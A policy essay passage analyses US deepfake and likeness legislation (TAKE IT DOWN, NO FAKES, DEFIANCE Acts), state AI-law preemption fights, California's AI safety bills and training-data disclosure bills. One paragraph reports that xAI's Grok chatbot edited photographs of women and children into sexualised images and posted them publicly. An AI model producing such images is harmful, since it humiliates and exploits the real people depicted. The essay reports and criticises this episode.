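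The reply is convincing on the need for speed, but it does not justify letting people make false requests without penalty. Congress could have punished knowingly false requests, as the NO FAKES Act would, without delaying removals. It could also have let an uploader show the platform proof of consent after the image came down. Platforms may still remove lawful images because they fear penalties, as the record of copyright notices suggests.

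### What has happened since May 2026

On the day the duty began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. The week before, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 companies, including Meta, Apple, Discord, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline.

The next day the FTC warned a dozen "nudify" websites, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In the template for those letters, FTC staff wrote that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform that had failed to comply. This is an ambitious reading of the Act, because a nudify site may show the image only to the customer, and a victim cannot request the removal of an image she does not know exists. But the Act also covers services that make nonconsensual images available in the regular course of business, which describes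 these sites fairly well.

In September the FTC was still asking for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It appears not to have fined anyone under the Act so far, and without figures on requests and removals, we cannot tell how many victims the 48-hour rule has helped.

In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. The Justice Department believes he is the first person convicted under the Act. It said he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. He had harassed women with real and fake nude images, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). He also posted AI images that showed boys from his community in sex acts with their mothers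 and grandmothers.

A judge later sentenced Strahler to 15 years, 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports. Most of that sentence must come from his other crimes, because the new offence carries two or three years. Existing law could already punish much of what he did, but experts in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

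### Did the Act deter anyone?

The best study of deterrence so far is discouraging. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after the House passed the bill on April 28, 2025. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, a notorious site for sexual deepfakes, closed because a service provider had cut it off. The study counts weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan, a large anonymous forum, and on two unnamed pornography sites.

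To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they built a "synthetic control" for each site, a mix of the site's other pornography sections weighted to track the deepfake section before April 28. Afterward, deepfake posts stayed at or above the mix on all three sites, and the increases lasted. A fall below it would have meant that the law or the closure had probably suppressed them. The researchers also found no sign that the sites were taking images down.

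Some of the rise may have another cause. AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would increase deepfake posts but not other pornography, so the control cannot separate their effect from that of users moving over from MrDeepfakes. On one of the unnamed sites, the rise began before the vote. The data also end eight months before the removal duty began, so the study tests the threat of prosecution, not the 48-hour rule.

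The closure of MrDeepfakes still shows how much effect one supplier can have. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities that make these images, recommends stricter rules for payment processors, file-sharing services and the sites that host AI models. SOPA's sponsors similarly tried to cut off pirate sites' income in 2012. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite less encouraging research, which found that site owners who lose one payment company often switch to another or to cryptocurrency.

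### Which harms are most common?

No agency counts deepfake victims. The available figures measure different things, such as people, images, money and uploads, so nobody can simply rank them.

Surveys are the best guide to how many young people are victims of sexual deepfakes. Thorn, a charity that works against child sexual abuse, reported in 2025 on a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight said they knew a victim personally. The country has roughly 34 million people of that age, so if the sample is representative, about two million of them have been victims. In February 2026, UNICEF projected from household surveys that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims in the past year. The true numbers could be higher, because respondents may be too ashamed to answer or may not know that an image exists.

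Website counts give more information about famous adults. In the study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the deepfake section of one unnamed site held 104,418 posts from 12,151 contributors, against 48,734 posts at MrDeepfakes. The unnamed site's section allows images only of adults famous enough to meet its rules, so it excludes the kind of victim a classmate would target. Campaigners' totals are harder to check. The singer and television personality Paris Hilton says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Open Magazine's *‘Over 50 Million Impacted’* (2026) gives the campaign's figure for all victims, but that figure should not be relied on without knowing who did the counting.

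The largest episode involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Around New Year 2026, users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of women and children to put them in bikinis or strip them further, and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It classified about 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on only about a hundred pictures in the sample. The New York Times, using a more cautious method, estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

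Both totals cover sexualised images, a wider category than the Act covers. The campaign group's count included images of people in underwear or swimwear. The group did not examine users' instructions, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. A realistic fake of a schoolgirl in a bikini might humiliate her without meeting the Act's definition of an intimate image.

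Voice-clone fraud is the hardest to measure. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to FTC data from 2025. That total covers every kind of impostor, including people who send text messages pretending to be a bank. It also includes only reported losses, and many victims never complain. Those who do usually cannot tell whether a caller used a clone, a recording or a good impression.

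The best-known number for performers comes from Sony Music, which told the British government in 2025 that it had removed more than 75,000 deepfakes of its artists. Sony Music made this count itself and reported it in a document meant to influence policy. The number measures uploads, and thousands of them may imitate the same few stars.

Sexual deepfakes probably harm the most people, and fraud probably costs victims the most money. Even if Sony's number is exact, replicas of performers affect a much smaller group. The NO FAKES Act's right for labels to sue and its long protection after death mainly serve that smaller group.

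### Matching harms to laws

| Harm | Law that reaches it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | TAKE IT DOWN Act; most states' laws on intimate images | Images that stop short of nudity; publishers nobody can identify |
| Sexual deepfake of a minor | The same, and laws on child sexual abuse images | Offenders who are themselves children |
| Voice-clone scam call | Ordinary fraud law | Criminals abroad |
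| Fake song in a singer's voice | State likeness laws such as Tennessee's; the NO FAKES Act if it passes | States without such laws |
| Faked speech, as in the case of the Maryland principal | Defamation law; the NO FAKES Act if it passes | No federal right to quick removal today |

The fraud row has the widest gap, because a new right to sue is no use against a caller abroad whom nobody can identify. Phone companies, banks and payment services are easier to find. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to change its impersonation rule to address advertising practices that help scammers, according to Newsroom America. But that rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, not of relatives, as when a caller uses a child's cloned voice. Steptoe, a law firm, lists a bill in Congress that would increase penalties for AI voice impersonation in robocalls. As of March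 2026 it had only been introduced.

Some legislators have targeted the tools instead. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Techdirt condemns the tools but thinks the ban is far too broad and violates the First Amendment. People depicted in Grok's images have also sued xAI, and Techdirt reports that xAI has sued a user. These cases may affect the makers of AI tools more than either federal measure, since the NO FAKES Act would exempt a general image generator and the TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly concerns publication.

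### The DEFIANCE Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not give victims a right to sue, so they depend on prosecutors to take offenders to court. The DEFIANCE Act would add that right. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent or recklessly ignored that possibility. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

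Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim who wins could collect $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead recover her actual damages plus the defendant's profits. The NO FAKES Act would set damages at $5,000 per work for an individual who posts a replica, so a victim with no measurable loss could collect thirty times as much under the DEFIANCE Act. It would also give her ten years to sue and let her ask the court for permission to use a pseudonym.

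Senator Cynthia Lummis blocked the bill in June 2024 because she thought it would bring a large number of lawsuits against platforms that were trying to remove deepfakes (Axios, 2024). The Senate passed it the next month, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, and ArcaMax links that vote to the outcry over Grok. Lummis's objection seems weak, since it would be hard to say that a platform knowingly shared an image if it did not know about the image or removed it on learning of it.

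Groups that usually distrust internet regulation support the DEFIANCE Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version, saying it would have little effect on valuable speech. Fight for the Future, which helped organise the 2012 protest against SOPA, praises the current version for the same reason in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. OpenAI risks little because the bill targets people who make and spread the images.

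Even so, the House had not voted by December 2, 2026. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) quoted unnamed sources who said Republican leaders were blocking the bill because they did not want its House sponsor, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to have a success before a possible presidential campaign. That is gossip from interested parties, though it would explain why a bill with Republican co-sponsors and hardly any declared opponents has not moved since January. Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote. Like the NO FAKES Act, the bill will expire on January 3, 2027 if it has not passed.

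### How a law for victims differs

| Provision | TAKE IT DOWN Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand removal? | The person shown, or someone that person authorises | The same, and a label without asking its artist |
| Deadline for removal | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| What counts as consent? | Agreement to publication, separate from agreement to make the image | A signed licence of up to ten years |
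| Who receives money? | The government, and the victim through restitution | Whoever sues, including a label |
| After death | No right for heirs | Up to 70 years |
| How can an uploader object? | No procedure | A notarised counter-notice |
| Penalty for a false request | None | At least $25,000 |

Most of the differences come from the purpose of each law. A business that buys the use of a voice needs a right that it can enforce itself and that continues after the singer's death. A victim of a sexual deepfake wants the image removed and the culprit punished, and would gain nothing from a right to license it. A label that wanted to use the TAKE IT DOWN Act would first need its singer's permission, which the labels' clause in the NO FAKES Act does not require.

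The last two rows show the opposite pattern. The NO FAKES Act, which the labels support, has more safeguards for people who post lawful material, perhaps because film studios and platforms bargained over it for three years, while people who post nude images had little support in Congress. The NO FAKES Act needs stronger safeguards, since it would cover satire and political speech as well as nudity. But a law written for victims can still give too little protection to people who post lawful material.

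A licensable right has one advantage over the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because its owner can sue. Under the 2025 Act, a victim whose local prosecutor is busy and whose FTC complaint goes unanswered has no other recourse. The DEFIANCE Act undermines the usual argument that a right to sue requires intellectual property. It would give victims a lawsuit, large damages and ten years to sue, without creating anything a company could buy. Congress could write a similar right for a school principal whose voice someone has faked, with exceptions for satire and news, and leave the licensing of singers' voices to a separate bill.

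## Rights holders and the fight over rules for AI developers

In Congress, rights holders' demands for likeness laws have become tied to safety rules for AI developers, in which record labels have no special stake. In 2025, the music industry's concerns helped delay a ban on state AI laws. A year later, the NO FAKES Act became part of a plan to override some of those laws.

### The 2025 moratorium

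In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters objected to a "patchwork" of state rules and feared losing ground to China. They wanted federal law to displace state law, which is known as preemption, although Congress had few AI rules to replace the state ones.

Under Senator Ted Cruz's version, a state that wanted a share of a new $500 million federal AI fund would have to stop regulating AI, CFO Dive reports. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee Cruz chairs, argued that the Commerce Department could pressure every state into accepting this condition by withholding broadband money.

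For the music industry, the best-known law at stake was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which it had promoted the year before. According to Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025), the industry also values state legislatures because they often move faster than Congress and because a company that complies with one state's rules may end up complying everywhere.

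Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee took up this concern. Senator Lindsey Graham told Privacy Daily (2025) that he accepted the need for uniform rules, but that Blackburn thought the text "may deny copyright protections." Cruz replied that the text did not affect the ELVIS Act in any way.

On June 29 Cruz nevertheless agreed with Blackburn to change the text to a five-year moratorium with exemptions for laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image, voice or likeness. In return, Axios (2025) reported, Blackburn dropped a planned amendment to remove the moratorium.

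### Would the exemption have worked?

The new text listed likeness and child-safety laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition probably applied to the whole list, partly because a comma separated the condition from the last item. They thought the ELVIS Act would fail the condition because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies.

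They seem to have overstated this, since the Act also covers human imitations, which were the subject of the Coca-Cola lawsuit. The provision on tools that copy a particular person would have been harder to defend, because makers of AI software are its obvious target. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took the opposite view of the clause, predicting that states would stretch the exemption to save laws it was never meant to cover. Either way, Tennessee would probably have had to argue the point in court.

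The laws that nobody had negotiated for were in more danger. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists dozens that Cantwell thought the deal would suspend:

- Colorado's rule that developers of high-risk AI systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.
- California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data.
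- Maine's ban on chatbots that mislead customers into thinking they are human.
- Laws in Washington, Montana and Arizona on election deepfakes.
- Robocall laws, some of them decades old, which treat automatic dialling machines differently from human callers.

Cantwell was trying to defeat the deal, so her list is the broadest plausible one. Her inclusion of criminal laws on intimate images looks doubtful, because in her passage on election deepfakes she assumes that laws with criminal penalties would survive. Her robocall example is more persuasive, and it matters because likeness laws do least about voice-clone fraud. If she was right, a singer could still have sued over a cloned song, but states would have lost some of their power over the machines that place scam calls.

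### Why the deal collapsed

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day after making it. She and Cantwell proposed removing the whole moratorium, and after 4 a.m. on July 1 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with even Cruz voting for removal. The only vote against came from Senator Thom Tillis, a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act who opposed the wider budget bill (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

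The fight was closer than the lopsided result suggests. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews counted four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. The other three and all 47 Democrats would have made only 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie. Blackburn's vote would have made 51. Once she changed sides, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to keep defending it. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had stayed.

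The music industry's influence may have been less decisive than it looks. Blackburn had named the ELVIS Act among her reasons for opposing the moratorium, but Cruz won her over for a day by offering the likeness exemption. If nobody else had objected, the result would probably have been a law that suspended state rules for AI developers and tried to spare the rules the music industry cared about.

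Other people did object to the moratorium. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. The conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Opponents also included most Republican governors, 37 state attorneys general, a coalition of more than 130 organisations, and a group of parents whose children had died after online harms.

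Some creators joined them. Erin McAnally, the head of Songwriters of North America, told senators on June 30 that even the compromise would deprive songwriters of protection (McAnally (2025)). The Writers Guild of America East asked people to phone their senators, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. It is less clear whether the record labels would have accepted the compromise of five years and an exemption. The RIAA's chief executive, Mitch Glazier, praised the Senate afterwards for rejecting "a proposed 10-year ban" (RIAA (2025)).

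The music industry deserves some credit for keeping Blackburn in opposition during June, but conservatives and child-safety campaigners did more to defeat the version that was about to pass. The vote mainly preserved states' freedom to pass new laws. California enacted its safety law for the largest AI developers in September 2025, and New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

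The industry's defence of state law was also conditional. McAnally wanted states to keep their powers until Congress enacted strong federal protections. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, said that states "have every right to take action" until Congress passed preemptive laws such as the NO FAKES Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. If Congress passed such laws, defenders of other state AI laws could lose these allies.

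### A likeness law in exchange for preemption

The White House tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing White House advisers to draft recommendations for Congress. The advisers published the recommendations as a framework on March 20, 2026. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, the framework went further than earlier White House documents by explicitly asking Congress to legislate.

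The White House recommended a federal law protecting people against unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. The RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes the recommendation at length and presents the bill as the answer to it. The White House was less helpful to rights holders on training data, saying it believed that training AI on copyrighted works was lawful and wanted the courts to settle the matter. The NO FAKES Act exempts the makers of general AI tools, so a likeness law costs them very little, whereas paying for training data could cost them a great deal.

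Blackburn had released her own 291-page draft two days earlier. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft broadly matched the framework but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the liability shield for websites.

In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a trade. The White House would support the NO FAKES Act, age-verification rules and the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from features such as endless scrolling. In return, Blackburn would support preempting some state AI laws.

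A bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a different exchange, and the four proposals would have affected state rules very differently.

| Proposal | Effect on state rules for AI developers | What Congress offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Suspended for ten years | Nothing |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Suspended for five years in states that took the money | A share of $500 million |
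| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years | A permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing centre, and a duty on some developers to address risks before release |
| Blackburn's package, June 2026 | Displaced only on subjects the package covered, according to Blackburn's office | The likeness bill, the children's safety bill and age checks |

The first two proposals would probably have suspended California's safety law, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have replaced it with a federal duty. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought this draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

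Blackburn's package is harder to judge because the negotiators never settled its scope. Under the narrow version her office described, Congress would have preempted state laws on children's online safety and likeness but left California's safety law in place, since neither federal bill deals with testing powerful models. But preemption that narrow would have given AI developers little of what they wanted. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that White House officials disagreed about how broad the preemption should be. The broader it was, the more state safety laws the likeness bill would have helped to remove.

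### How a popular bill carries an unpopular one

A hypothetical Senate vote shows how bundling works. Ending debate takes 60 votes. Suppose 45 senators want preemption, 30 dislike it but care more about passing the likeness and child-safety bills, and 25 will vote against any package that contains it. Preemption would fail alone with 45 votes but could get 75 if bundled with those bills, and it would still reach 60 if half of the 30 refused.

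A package also makes opposition embarrassing, because a senator who votes against it over the preemption clause will have to explain a vote against protecting children from predators and singers from voice clones. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, reported that the deal could be Republicans' last chance before the midterms to defend their claim to be the pro-family party.

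Offering the NO FAKES Act in exchange for preemption works only while the Act has broad support but no floor time. If the 30 senators in the middle expected it to pass alone, they would have no reason to accept preemption. Cruz favours preemption, but he had reportedly told Trump that the package could not pass, which makes it less likely that he held the bill up to use it as leverage.

In Yandle's terms, victims' groups and performers would have been the Baptists for two sets of bootleggers, the labels and the AI developers. Bundling could also turn weak capture into strong capture. If Congress attached a broad ban on state safety rules to the likeness law, the harm from that ban would count against the law, and no one could judge the size of that harm from the labels' clause.

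### Who wanted the trade, and how it failed

Blackburn and the White House were its main supporters, for different reasons. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and had spent years on both bills. The White House wanted preemption and had failed to get it without her. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that officials met conservative advocacy groups and RAINN, and separately met representatives reportedly from Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. RAINN and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which was also invited, both endorse the NO FAKES Act, but attending a meeting does not mean they endorsed the trade.

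The RIAA, which represents record labels, praised the NO FAKES Act in June for creating "one national rule" on replicas. That is an argument for preempting state likeness laws, but there is no good evidence that the RIAA asked Congress to override state rules on anything else.

Child-safety groups objected to the package because it would override state laws. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank sympathetic to preemption, thought the package conceded too much in return because the children's and likeness bills would restrict online speech. ITIF, a technology think tank, called in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) for Congress to handle the subjects separately.

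Miller noted in July, in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026), that the House had passed its own children's safety package. That package lacked the duty of care that Blackburn considered essential, so even if the Senate had passed her version, the two chambers would still have had to settle that dispute.

On July 20 Trump met Blackburn and Cruz at the White House and did not endorse the package. Punchbowl News later reported that Cruz would support it after all, but the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, 2026). In late September, after Trump met with AI executives, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). By early December there were no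 reports that Congress had passed any version of the package.

State safety laws remained in place because the deal failed, but the failure had little to do with the merits of those laws. The deal required agreement on children's safety, speech, copyright and states' rights all at once. Combining bills can win votes for an unpopular clause, but it also brings in the opponents of every other bill in the package.

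### Hollywood and California's safety bills

Performers have sometimes supported rules for AI developers that did not specifically benefit performers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophes such as an attack that caused mass casualties. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes SB 1047 as a narrow bill that much of the industry nevertheless fought hard.

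SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, as did more than 125 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures in an open letter, including J.J. Abrams and Jane Fonda. The major film studios and record labels were not prominent in the campaign.

Self-interest does not explain the union's support for SB 1047 well, because the bill did not cover voices, faces or training data and would not have made it harder for studios to replace actors with replicas. The union may have hoped that stricter rules would slow AI companies down or win it useful allies, but its members may simply have been worried about the same dangers as other people. Their fame helped the bill get attention, much as fame had helped the musicians who fought the labels in 2000.

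On September 17, Newsom signed the two likeness bills that SAG-AFTRA had sponsored. Twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law based on a model's size could create a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. After amendments, the likeness bills placed little burden on the studios, while SB 1047 faced determined opposition from companies that are among the state's largest employers and taxpayers.

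Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the liability and audit rules that companies had disliked most, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Hollywood was much less visible this time, as the bill was likely to pass and had less need of famous supporters. There was apparently no comparable open letter, and it is unclear how much SAG-AFTRA did for the bill.

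The union is still interested in the subject. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026) lists it among the backers of a March 2026 declaration calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Signing is weak evidence of commitment, since it takes little effort and more than 40 organisations backed the declaration. Still, it is hard to see what an actors' union would gain commercially from such a ban that it could not get more easily in a contract.

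### What the training-data bills would disclose

The music companies' lobbying reports list three federal bills on AI training data. Supporters call them transparency measures. Safety campaigners also use the word "transparency", so it matters who would receive the information and what it would contain.

Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on their work could obtain a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to hand over records that identify the works it used. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The NO FAKES Act would use the same kind of subpoena to identify anonymous uploaders. Harvey Mason Jr., the head of the Recording Academy, calls the TRAIN Act "a vital step toward ensuring transparency". The bill's Senate sponsors include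 Blackburn and Peter Welch, a co-sponsor of the NO FAKES Act.

The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would require developers to send the US Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in a model's training data before releasing the model, even if no one has complained.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo first introduced in 2023, would require the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what developers of widely used models must disclose. The 2023 text covered training data, a model's known limitations, its results on standard tests, and precautions for questions about biological or chemical synthesis and cybersecurity.

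| Bill | Who gets the information? | Use in copyright claims | Use in assessing dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | The copyright owner who asks | High | Almost none |
| CLEAR Act | The Copyright Office | High | Slight |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | The FTC and the public | Moderate | Real, if the rules require detailed test results |

Training data affects what a model can do. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed documents related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The resulting model knew much less about the subject, and it was hard to teach it that knowledge again, but its general abilities hardly changed. It would be useful for a regulator to know whether a developer had filtered its data in this way.

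A list of copyrighted works would be a poor way to find out whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities. It could include thousands of virology papers, since scientific publishers own copyrights too, without showing whether the model had learned anything dangerous from them. It would leave out government reports, which American copyright does not cover, and any songs it listed would be irrelevant. Finding out whether a model can assist in a cyberattack takes testing, which the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts do not require.

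The two narrower bills reasonably address a different problem. A songwriter cannot sue over training without knowing that it happened, and only the developer knows. Legislators who want to assess catastrophic risks would still need something like SB 53, and a vote for training-data transparency should not count as a vote for such a bill.

### Do these rules favour large AI developers?

Cruz promoted the 2025 moratorium as a victory for "Little Tech", arguing that only large companies can afford to comply with many state laws. This is plausible for rules that apply to companies of every size, but he gave no cost figures, and legislators can avoid the problem by exempting smaller developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and SB 1047 would have exempted any start-up that could not spend $100 million on training a model.

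Copyright has no such threshold, and the sums are much larger. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded. It raised $13 billion from investors that month, more than eight times the settlement. CCIA puts a typical start-up's total capital at $8.7 million, which would cover 2,900 books at the same rate.

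The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic was paying for piracy. The judge in the case had ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, so a start-up that bought its books could avoid that cost. Rights holders want to require licences instead. Press reports valued OpenAI's 2024 licensing deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Google's with Reddit at about $60 million a year. If Congress or the courts made such licences compulsory, a new developer would need many deals before it could compete. Companies that trained their models before the rule changed might owe damages, but they would already have the models and the revenue to pay with.

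Small developers can sometimes get licences, though on terms that strengthen the rights holder. Universal Music sued the song generator Udio in 2024 and settled in October 2025 with an agreement to launch a licensed service together. Udio then stopped letting customers download the songs they made, which keeps those songs off the streaming services where they would compete with Universal's artists. This resembles the control over entry and substitutes that Stigler described. Songwriters may also gain if the labels share the money.

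Licensing rules could burden small firms less if fees rose with revenue, as they often do when restaurants and radio stations pay for music through a collecting society such as ASCAP. The TRAIN Act deals only with disclosure and covers developers of any size, so it would not reduce the burden in this way. A small developer would have to keep detailed records of its data and answer each subpoena without the lawyers a large developer already has, or risk the presumption that it had copied the work.
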